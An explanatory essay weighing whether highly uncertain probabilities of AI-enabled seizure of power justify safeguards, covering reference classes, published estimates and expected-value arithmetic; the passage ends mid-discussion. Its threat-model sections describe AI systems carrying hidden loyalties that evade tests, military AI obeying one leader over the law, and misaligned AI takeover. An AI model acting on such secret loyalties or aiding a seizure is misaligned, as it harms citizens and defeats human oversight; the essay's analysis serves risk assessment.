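# Whether a very wide range of probabilities for AI-enabled seizure of power still justifies prioritizing safeguards

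## What is in dispute, and what is an irreducibly wide prior?

AI-enabled seizure of power is the use of advanced artificial intelligence by one person or a small group to take illegitimate control of one or more states. It has not happened and may never happen. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it, without a probability that anyone can defend. Someone who starts from the record of coups in long-established democracies will arrive at a figure close to zero. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forum writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The two figures are estimates of somewhat different outcomes, because controlling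 humanity's future goes beyond controlling one state.

Is there still good reason to pay for safeguards when disagreement is this wide? If so, should preventing an AI-enabled seizure of power take priority over addressing the other dangers of AI?

### How AI could make a seizure possible

Taking over a state has always required helpers. Soldiers have to occupy the buildings, officials have to carry out the decrees, and any of them can refuse, leak or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might gradually lose influence to AI, describes how security forces can restrain a government, either by overthrowing it or standing aside while others do, or by refusing particular orders. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, notes that autocrats have usually hired for loyalty over talent, because a general who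 can win a war is also well placed to stage a coup. As a result, their states are badly run. AI offers autocrats a way to watch their subordinates more closely or replace them with machines.

The research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in April 2025. The report describes three dangers that could follow from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

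One risk is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty to its leader. For example, a rival power might threaten war, so the army wants robot soldiers quickly, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

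A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives of leading AI companies creating such loyalties. An executive with a mostly AI research staff could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build the loyalty into its successors, until an army or ministry bought models whose loyalty its tests had failed to detect. In early 2025, researchers could train models to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

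The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people hold capabilities that nobody else has. They might design new weapons without human engineers who could blow the whistle, or hack the army's existing robots. They would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when those battalions could keep the rest from intervening. A wide lead over competitors would make this much easier. No company had one in June 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another (Cotra, 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*). Such a lead could open quickly if one company automated AI research before the others did.

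Davidson and colleagues describe how an AI-enabled seizure of power could happen, but they expressly make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. They still hold that the threat warrants countermeasures.

Those countermeasures are the safeguards in dispute, meaning technical, legal or institutional measures that would make a seizure less likely or easier to stop. Developers could audit models for secret loyalties and secure their systems even against their own executives. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Besides money, some safeguards need the agreement of the people they would constrain. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) draws three protections from the handling of nuclear weapons: authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one point of control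 can reach, and checking the orders themselves, for instance by requiring a second party's consent. Commanders have reason to want the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist checks on their orders, which usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster facing an unfamiliar event usually begins with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The events that count as similar form the reference class. An insurer pricing a life policy for a 50-year-old man can look up the death rate of 50-year-old men. But the customer also smokes, cycles to work and has two parents in their nineties, and each of these facts puts him in a group with a different death rate. The mortality tables do not show which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which arises because one event belongs to many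 classes with different frequencies.

A president of the United States using AI to stay in power unlawfully would belong with coups in mature democracies, which almost never happen, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It would also belong with slides from democracy into dictatorship, which are rare but do occur, and with coups of every kind, which are more common in states that mix democracy with autocracy. Someone impressed by the technology might compare it instead with conflicts in which one side acquired far better weapons than the other.

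The choice is hard because mature democracies have avoided coups in a world where soldiers could refuse to take part, and AI may remove that check. If soldiers' refusals explain the low rate of coups, the rate is a poor guide to a country with an automated army. But the rate may instead be low because citizens accept only elections as a route to power, and because courts, legislatures and rival agencies would all resist a coup. Much of that might survive automation. No mature democracy has yet had an army without soldiers, so the historical record cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

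Common advice is to use the most specific reference class for which there are data. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, defends this advice and shows that even when the data on a narrower class are vague, one can often infer a precise frequency for it from a broader class. This is little help here because the narrow class, attempts to take a state with AI that surpasses human experts, has no members. Carrying over a frequency from the broader class makes sense only if the extra detail makes no known difference, and the whole argument here is about the difference such AI would make.

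Treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help either. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) finds variants of the problem in subjectivism, the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, and in other rivals to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Philosophers had usually regarded the problem as a defect of frequentism. A subjectivist who accepts any internally consistent set of beliefs avoids it, but has no explanation of why such beliefs should guide anyone's actions. If subjectivists instead require beliefs to match frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

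Hájek's own remedy, treating every probability as conditional, solves only part of the problem. There is then one chance of a seizure given a mature democracy and another given a state with an automated army, and the two do not conflict. But Hájek concedes that we must still decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, argues similarly that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief must still decide which objective considerations should constrain it.

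### When a wide prior is irreducible

A prior is the probability, or spread of probabilities, someone assigns before weighing evidence specific to the case. The prior is wide when several reference classes are defensible and their frequencies differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. It is irreducibly wide if the available evidence cannot narrow it before a decision is due. Fifty years of experience with automated armies might narrow it considerably, but a minister who has to sign a procurement contract in the spring will not have that experience to draw on.

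Informative evidence doesn't always narrow the range of probabilities. If one forecaster puts the chance of a seizure at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10, both may then see news that they consider ten times more likely if a seizure is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each forecaster's odds by ten. The first forecaster moves to about 1 in 10,000 and the second to slightly better than even, but their odds still differ by the same factor as before.

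### Two meanings of a wide prior

People use "a wide prior" to mean two different things, and much of the argument about safeguards depends on which one they mean.

It can mean a weighted spread. A forecaster thinks that the true chance of a seizure may be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and gives each possibility a third of their confidence. This spread covers four orders of magnitude, but it has a mean:

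(0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.034

For this one decision, the forecaster's three values combine into a single probability of about 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from the highest value.

It can also mean an unweighted set of the same three numbers, with no view about how much confidence each deserves. This is called an imprecise probability. It has no mean, because a mean requires weights, and counting the three equally is already a choice of weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as a committee inside one person's head, with each member holding a definite probability consistent with the evidence.

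Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the probability of a seizure by a tenth, and that the harm of a seizure is valued at $100 billion. The safeguard's expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the harm, which is $10 billion times the probability of a seizure without the safeguard. This equals the cost at a break-even probability of 1%, above which the safeguard is worth buying.

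| State of belief | Probability of seizure | Expected benefit | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted spread, equal weights | about 3.4% | about $337 million | Yes |
| Weighted spread, weights of 90%, 9% and 1% from lowest to highest | about 0.11% | about $11 million | No |
| Unweighted set | 0.001%, 0.1% or 10% | $100,000, $10 million or $1 billion | The members disagree |

If the probabilities in the range are weighted, the calculation always gives an answer, however wide the range is. But that answer can reverse when the weights change, and justifying the weights means going back to the reference classes. If the probabilities are unweighted, there may be no answer until the decision-maker adopts a further rule for cases where they support different choices, and the candidate rules lead to different decisions. No such rule is needed when every probability in the set supports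 the same choice, as would have happened if the same safeguard had cost $50,000.

Philosophers disagree about whether holding an unweighted set of probabilities is reasonable or a failure to think hard enough. The usual argument for sets compares two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one that nobody knows anything about. Someone restricted to single probabilities gives heads 0.5 for both, despite the very different evidence. With sets, the tested coin gets 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the full range from 0 to 1. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence affects how the estimates change, since another toss barely moves the estimate for the tested coin but moves the other a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures the difference in evidence, but objects that it cannot justify preferring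 to bet on the tested coin, as many people do. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, insisted that people can decline to name a number because they have judged that the evidence does not support one, and not because they are confused about their own beliefs.

Using a set of probabilities also has a drawback. If the set for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1, it generally still does after ordinary updating on evidence, so a person who starts by ruling out nothing cannot learn. A set that runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 avoids this problem because evidence shifts the range, though it may stay wide.

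### The absolute claim and the comparative claim

The case for acting on AI-enabled seizure of power has two conclusions that need different support. The absolute claim is that some safeguards are worth their cost. Showing this requires a safeguard whose break-even probability is below any reasonable estimate of the risk, or one whose other benefits justify its cost even if the risk is negligible. The comparative claim is that this risk deserves priority over other AI risks. Showing this also requires knowing how likely and how bad the other risks are, and how much an extra dollar or researcher would achieve against each.

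Neither claim implies the other. A cheap audit can be worth buying against a low-priority danger, and every known measure against the gravest danger could cost more than it is worth.

Writers on the subject often move from the absolute claim to the comparative one. Davidson and colleagues argue in absolute terms that the threat is concerning enough to mitigate despite the uncertainty, but the summary of their report calls prevention "a top priority" for anyone committed to democracy and freedom. 80,000 Hours makes the comparative claim openly, counting extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems while admitting that it is highly uncertain about the problem's scope. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours ranks the problem second. Extreme power concentration is broader than seizure of power, because it includes a small group becoming so rich, or gaining so much control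 over what people know, that it doesn't need to seize power.

80,000 Hours ranks misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems take control for their own ends, above AI-enabled seizure of power. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in one institution after another without anyone seizing power, is another competing priority. The probabilities of these two risks are also disputed, so any ranking has to compare uncertain quantities. 80,000 Hours bases its ranking of AI-enabled seizure of power on the scale of the possible harm and on how neglected the problem is. It found only a few dozen people working on it. It is less sure that the problem can be solved, and because badly executed plans could backfire, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

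The risks also overlap. Davidson and colleagues see a close analogy between a secret loyalty, which someone installs on purpose, and a deceptive aim that arises unintentionally in training. An audit that could find either would protect against both seizure and misaligned takeover, so a funder could judge it worth paying for without deciding which risk matters more.

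## How far apart are the estimates, and can evidence narrow them?

Few people have published a number for the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power, and the overall figures run from about 10% to somewhat over 50%. The range spans several orders of magnitude only if it includes the historical record of coups and the views of sceptics who think a seizure very unlikely but give no figure.

### The published numbers

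In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, the host asked Davidson how high the risk was for the United States. He said 10%, called the number "very made up", and did not specify a time period.

Davidson thought some of the preconditions fairly likely: that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that few effective checks constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want to use their systems to gain a bit more influence. He was less sure of two further steps, and suggested 40% for each. First, an executive would have to do something egregious, such as ordering that an AI be made secretly loyal to them, before anyone had made that hard to do. Second, the scheme would have to work, which means getting that loyalty into military systems and being confident that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing its own aims.

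Two steps with a 40% chance each give 16%, which he treated as in the same rough range as 10%. He also said the answer should perhaps be higher, because a head of state could stage a coup, not only a company. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 29%. The same reasoning therefore supports anything from 10% to almost 30%.

A month earlier, Davidson had discussed the risk over the next 5 and 30 years in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). Nathan Labenz, who rebroadcast the interview as Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, summarised Davidson's view as roughly a 10% chance over 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. Labenz doesn't name a country, but the second figure helps separate the general risk of coups from the risk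 AI adds.

nonplus reached the figure of about 23% by mixing gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were themselves more detailed gut estimates, and describes the ranges as wide. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

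These estimates cover different events. A president who used AI to become dictator of the United States would count towards Davidson's 10%, but would count towards the 23% only if fewer than 25 people ended up controlling humanity's future as a result. An autocracy that outgrew every other country would count towards the 23% even without a coup in the United States.

The 23% is also conditional on controllable superintelligence being developed this century. To get an unconditional estimate, someone who gives that a 50% chance should halve the figure to about 11.5%, then add the chance that a seizure happens without such superintelligence.

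The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years. A reader who sees 10% in one place and 0.35% in another could easily mistake the same estimate for a thirtyfold disagreement. According to Labenz, though, Davidson expects most of the risk to fall between the point where AI becomes extremely powerful and the point where governments have learned to control its use.

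At the top of the range, the forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives stable autocracy a probability of more than 50% as the default result of the current course. Its writer argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure will all respond too slowly, but expects parts of the argument to prove wrong. A country could reach stable autocracy without anyone seizing power, so this figure isn't comparable to Davidson's. Such mismatches are common. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile, says that some people in the field worry mostly about the head of an AI company taking over the world, others about a head of state doing so, and others about economic forces that would empower a few people who never planned it.

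There are also few independent opinions. Davidson works at Forethought, and Forethought's newsletter published the post by nonplus. Both put the danger at 10% or more, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

### What the record of coups supports

The usual argument for a much lower figure is that successful coups in mature democracies are almost unknown. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside the most mature democracies. To turn such a count into a probability, one has to decide which cases to include, whether the question is about one country or any country, and how long a period to consider.

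If the world averaged about 140 independent countries between 1950 and 2000, those 50 years contain 7,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. Twenty mature democracies observed for 75 years make 1,500 country-years. Suppose none of them had a successful military coup. Dividing zero by 1,500 gives a rate of exactly zero, but nobody believes that a coup in a mature democracy is impossible.

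Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 paper, faced the same difficulty with human extinction, which has never happened either. He used a standard prior that amounts to adding half an event to the count and one trial to the total. For military coups in mature democracies, this gives:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ (1,500 + 1) ≈ 0.00033

That is about 1 in 3,000 per country per year. Applying the same formula to other ways of counting, and assuming a constant yearly rate, gives the following results.

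| Cases counted | Whose risk | In one year | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 military coups worldwide, 1950–2000 | At least one country somewhere | 98% | Practically certain |
| The same 200 coups | An average country | 2.9% | 58% |
| No military coups in mature democracies | One mature democracy | 0.03% | 1% |
| No military coups in mature democracies | At least one of 20 mature democracies | 0.7% | 18% |
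| Elected leaders who dismantled a mature democracy, counting Venezuela | One mature democracy | 0.1% | 3% |
| The same, counting Venezuela and Hungary | One mature democracy | 0.17% | 5% |

Including Venezuela and Hungary in the class multiplies the estimate by five, and whether they belong there is a matter of judgement. Davidson described Venezuela as a pretty healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power and removed nearly all the checks on the presidency. He said people had thought Hungary's democracy promising and fairly robust, but also that the most extreme cases of this kind had not begun in mature democracies like the United States. The 58% for an average country is a poor guide to almost any real country, because coups recur in the same places.

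None of these methods gives a probability anywhere near 1 in 100,000. For the formula to give a 30-year chance that low, the record would have to cover about 1.5 million country-years without a coup, and the whole world adds only about 200 a year. The formula isn't neutral, because when there are no coups to count, the numerator is just the added half-event. Someone who began with a strong belief that such coups cannot happen would get a lower result, but they would need some reason for that belief other than the record itself.

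These are also rates for coups of every kind, and a safeguard against AI-enabled seizure can reduce only the risk that involves AI. The widest disagreement is over how much risk AI adds. If Labenz's summary is right, Davidson thinks AI adds about eight percentage points over 30 years. A sceptic could accept the 2% for ordinary coups and still hold that AI adds a thousandth of a percentage point. The history of coups contradicts neither view, because none of those coups involved AI that surpasses human experts.

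The record of democracies is also irrelevant to part of the 23%, because one of the two largest routes in that estimate involves a country that is already an autocracy. The nearest precedents for that route are empires and arms races. Davidson mentioned some of these to 80,000 Hours, including the British Empire, built largely on the Industrial Revolution, and the longbow, with which a small English force beat the French at Agincourt. These examples suggest that a new technology can give one side such an advantage, but not how often, because nobody has counted the times it failed to.

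### An earlier attempt with many reference classes

Freitas-Groff's paper is the fullest example of applying many reference classes to a closely related question. It concerns superhuman AI causing extinction or taking over resources with no human group behind it, so its numbers can't be used as estimates of the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power.

He collected cases that superhuman AI might resemble and looked up or estimated how often each had gone badly. Among known extinction threats such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, the highest estimate of human extinction within 50 years was 0.056%. For threatening inventions, the estimates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%. He also estimated what share of species dies out when a far more capable species appears, as many large animals did soon after humans arrived. Those estimates went as high as 67%. His prior probability that AI would cause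 human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these groups of cases.

For AI control of the resources humans now hold, the range was 5% to 60%. Most of the figures behind it are shares of resources, such as the share of land that humans use, so the range roughly describes how much AI would control, not how likely it is to take everything. Even so, the same person using the same method got a range that spans a factor of about 1,700 for human extinction and 12 for control of resources. Human extinction has no precedent, while capable species and large organisations have taken over resources many times. Seizure of power lies in between, since people have often seized states but never with AI of this kind.

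Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff found the objection informative but not damning, since some reference classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. His own worry grew as he gave more weight to what humans have done to other animals. For seizure of power, the same check exposes something questionable in both low and high estimates. A figure near 1% over 30 years relies on treating a future American army as an army of people, while one of 10% or more relies on a series of steps that someone has judged plausible one by one, without frequency data for any of them.

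### Reasons for a lower number

Sceptics who want to go below the base rate, or to deny that AI adds much to it, need to explain why a seizure would fail. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, offers an explanation based partly on experience commanding a company in the US military. He disputes the idea that rogue AI could overthrow governments by force. To overthrow them this way, AI would have to capture an existing arsenal, build its own, or persuade armed forces to stand down.

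The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler's company alone had roughly $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, and he says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most such equipment is offline, physically secured and operated by people. Replacing it would be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete, and the command system for nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he considers the whole sequence improbable because so many unlikely things have to happen together.

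Only part of this applies to a seizure by people. Steckler's rogue AI has to want power and then get hold of weapons that belong to someone else. A president who wants to stay in office unlawfully already has the motive and lawful command of the armed forces. A coup also doesn't require defeating the whole military. Davidson told AXRP that having 10% of the military's AI systems secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He was drawing on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to expect that everyone else will go along.

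Steckler's point about slowness applies fully here. As long as people fly the helicopters and launch the drones, their ability to refuse remains a check on coups. Davidson himself raised a related doubt, that it might be too hard to make all of a future military's AI systems secretly loyal to one master. There would be hundreds of different systems controlling different equipment, and contractors and perhaps other AI systems would review the designs.

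An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of many unlikely steps depends heavily on how many steps the writer lists. Five steps at 40% each give a probability of about 1%, and ten give about 1 in 10,000, so describing the same story in more detail can lower the result a hundredfold. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A country that had automated its army and let the president choose whom the machines obey would have removed several obstacles at once, and the remaining ones would be weaker there than in an ordinary country. There may also be several routes to the same result, and their probabilities add up. These problems apply to Davidson's two steps as well as to Steckler's longer list, although errors compound less over two steps.

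Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026, describe a different obstacle. A dictator who replaces officials with AI still needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain it, and cannot evaluate their work. The dictator then depends on a few unreliable subordinates instead of many. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers could delay a warning or make a recognition system fail at the right moment without anyone in the palace noticing.

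Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years, and American companies will operate its main AI data centre. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

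It is less clear that this makes a seizure unlikely. If engineers can betray a ruler, they can also help a challenger or take power themselves, and either would be a seizure by a small group. Foreign control over the supply of AI restrains a Gulf monarch but not the leader of a country that builds its own AI. The argument also assumes that AI will keep needing human maintainers, but Gunitsky reports meeting a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it soon would not.

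Political scientists also disagree about the direction of the effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use it to root out officials who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies respond with new laws. Both could be right if AI is good at finding disloyal officials but can't govern well in their place.

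### A reason for a higher number

Cotra gives no probability either, but she explains why the past might be a poor guide. Defending against AI-enabled hacking, fraud and drones increasingly requires AI. In time, every military would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If one company then pulled far ahead by automating AI research first, the police and the army would have to rely on that company's systems for protection against the company itself.

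Cotra's disagreement with Steckler is fairly specific. She expects competition to make militaries dependent on AI, while he thinks bureaucracy, cost and the amount of old equipment will prevent this from happening quickly. She also allows for a company using exclusive access to develop new weapons. That would avoid the military's slow purchasing, but someone would still have to manufacture the weapons, which is another obstacle Steckler raises. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. That fits with nonplus's breakdown, in which heads of government account for most of the danger.

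### What evidence could settle

Evidence can bring two forecasters' odds closer together if it settles a step on which they disagree, but evidence that changes both forecasters' odds by the same factor leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The two forecasters below are invented, and each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step within 30 years | Sceptic | Worried forecaster |
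|---|---|---|
| A major army automates far enough to act without soldiers' consent | 1% | 80% |
| Someone in a position to exploit this attempts a seizure | 20% | 50% |
| The attempt succeeds | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of a seizure by this route | 0.05% | 16% |

The two final figures differ by a factor of 320, mostly because of the first step. If the army does automate, that step is certain, and the sceptic's estimate rises to 5% and the worried forecaster's to 20%, only a factor of four apart. Evidence in the other direction would also narrow the gap. If a decade passed with little automation and the worried forecaster cut the 80% to 10%, their final figure would fall from 16% to 2%.

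Several of the disputed steps can be tested this way. Procurement records can show how many weapons still need a person to launch or fire them, and Steckler reports that pilots still operate most of today's "AI-enabled" drones. People who track AI capabilities can see whether the gap between the leading companies is growing. Lawyers can establish whom a military robot would have to obey. Davidson suspects that under current US law it might be entirely legal to program one to follow the president's instructions.

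Detecting secret loyalties is the easiest of these questions to study by experiment. Davidson proposes having one team plant a hidden loyalty in a model and another team try to find it. If the second team kept finding it as models improved, the worried forecaster would have to lower the 40% chance that a seizure succeeds, at least for seizures that depend on secrecy. Repeated failures would be evidence against the sceptic's estimate. The experiment could produce either result within months and cost very little compared with rearming a military.

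Other parts of the disagreement would remain even with all of this evidence. Whether a particular leader would attempt a seizure depends on intentions that the leader has strong reasons to hide, and that may not form until the means exist. Nobody can test how courts, voters and rival agencies would react to a coup by an automated army. The chance of a seizure also depends on which safeguards people adopt, which depends partly on how worried they are. If a forecast of 16% frightened a legislature into acting and no seizure followed, nobody would learn whether the forecast had been too high.

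### How far "irreducible" is justified

Much of the apparent spread comes from people estimating different things. When everyone estimates the same event, such as a seizure of the United States within 30 years that would not have happened without AI, the disagreement shrinks but remains large. Davidson's reasoning supports figures from 10% to nearly 30%. Someone who accepts Steckler's view of military change, and doubts that a secret loyalty could survive inspection, could reasonably say less than 0.1%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and no existing data set is enough to show which is closer to the truth.

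A minister who has to sign a procurement contract in the spring can narrow almost none of that range before then. A charitable funder deciding whether to renew a research grant in three years can probably narrow it, because by then there could be results from detection experiments and three more years of procurement records. For that funder, paying for the experiments may be more useful than further argument about reference classes.

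The most informative evidence is also the last to arrive. Seeing an army automate would bring the two invented forecasters' estimates closer together than any other evidence could, but by then the minister would have bought the machines and decided whose orders they follow.

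## Does the expected-value case survive thousandfold uncertainty?

A minister who cannot narrow the range of estimates may still be able to decide. The usual argument relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This calculation requires only the weighted mean of the estimates, so a safeguard can be worth buying even if it would be a waste of money under most of them.

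The argument is sound for many purchases, but it depends far less on the width of the range than people often suppose.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a seizure of power would cost a country 1,000 units. A safeguard costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of a seizure by a fifth. If p is the probability without the safeguard, the expected benefit is:

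0.2 × p × 1,000 = 200p

This equals the cost of 1 unit when p is 1/200, so the break-even probability is 0.5%.

Ministers think p lies between 0.001% and 10%, a 10,000-fold range. They are unsure even of the order of magnitude, so they use a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten the same weight. A quarter of their credence (degree of belief) goes to values between 0.001% and 0.01%, and another quarter to values between 1% and 10%.

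The safeguard's benefit is 200 times p, so it is worth 20 units if p is 10% and 0.002 units if p is 0.001%. The average benefit is therefore 200 times the average p, and nothing else about the spread affects the decision. A minister who is certain that p is 1% should make the same choice as one whose credence is spread over four orders of magnitude with an average of 1%.

For a log-uniform distribution from a to b, the density at p is 1 ÷ (p × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. To find the mean, multiply the density by p, which cancels the p underneath, and add up the result from a to b. This gives:

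mean = (b − a) ÷ ln(b/a)

With the ministers' range, that is:

(0.1 − 0.00001) ÷ ln(10,000) ≈ 0.011

The mean is about 1.1%, so the safeguard's expected benefit is about 2.2 units, and its price is 1 unit. The median is only 0.1%, and at that probability the safeguard would be worth 0.2 units. About two thirds of the ministers' credence lies below the break-even probability, so they think the true risk is probably too low to justify the safeguard. They should still buy it because its expected benefit exceeds its price.

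### Why the top of the range decides the result

About 90% of the mean comes from values between 1% and 10%, even though they have only a quarter of the credence. Moving the upper end of the range therefore affects the mean much more than moving the lower end.

| Range of p | Mean | Expected benefit | Worth 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 10% | 1.1% | 2.2 units | Yes |
| 0.001% to 1% | 0.14% | 0.3 units | No |
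| 0.00001% to 10% | 0.7% | 1.4 units | Yes |
| 0.001% to 50% | 4.6% | 9.2 units | Yes |

Lowering the top of the range from 10% to 1% makes the safeguard fail the expected-value test. Lowering the bottom a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million, reduces the mean probability by only a third. The safeguard would fail if the top dropped to just over 4%, but the bottom would have to fall to about 1 in 5 billion.

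A sceptic can argue against the safeguard without ruling out high probabilities completely. Suppose the ministers keep the original range but give less than a quarter of their credence to values between 1% and 10%, and split the rest equally among the three tenfold ranges below. The safeguard then passes only if the 1% to 10% range keeps at least 9.4% of their credence.

The case therefore depends on how credible a probability of several per cent is. Davidson's 10% for the United States is at the top of the invented range. Someone persuaded by Steckler that people will still be flying the helicopters in 30 years has a reason to cap the range well below that. Uncertainty alone does not answer Steckler, because a range from 0.001% to 1% also spans a factor of a thousand, and the safeguard fails the expected-value test there. Even someone who finds Davidson's reasoning plausible might lower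 such an unreliable estimate before using it.

### When the mean is not enough

The calculation assumes that the safeguard cuts the risk by a fifth whether the risk is high or low, which may be wrong. An audit might stop a half-hearted executive in a company with strong internal controls, where the risk was small anyway, but do little against one who has already put allies in charge of the auditors. Suppose the safeguard cuts the risk by a fifth when p is below 1%, but by only a twentieth when p is above it. The mean of p is still 1.1%, but the expected benefit falls from 2.2 units to 0.7, and the safeguard no longer passes the expected-value test. The safeguard has to work when p is high, because those cases supplied nearly all of the original 2.2 units.

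The calculation also covers only one small purchase. If every further safeguard cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, the second is worth about 1.7 units, the third 1.4, the fourth 1.1 and the fifth 0.9, which is less than it costs. So the argument can justify some spending without justifying every proposed safeguard. It also doesn't show that preventing a seizure of power deserves priority over addressing other dangers.

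### Two ways to average rival estimates

A funder often has to combine a few estimates from other people. If one forecaster puts the chance of a seizure of power at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the two forecasters' odds are 1 to 99,999 and 1 to 9. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 949, or a probability of about 0.1%. In the worked example, the safeguard is worth 10 units at the arithmetic mean and 0.2 units at the geometric mean, so it is worth buying only if the arithmetic mean is used.

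*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) used the geometric mean to reach a much lower estimate of AI risk than most people in the field had given. The essay is about AI escaping human control and permanently disempowering humanity, so its figures don't cover people using AI to seize power. It won a third prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

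Bates took a model that breaks the catastrophe into six steps and asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplying the six together. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or higher.

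The forecasts bunch at the low end because later steps can't make up for one low answer. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a final step that is certain doesn't raise the result.

### What the method was for

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* attributes this to the habit of multiplying single best guesses.

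The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average and almost no chance of being empty. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

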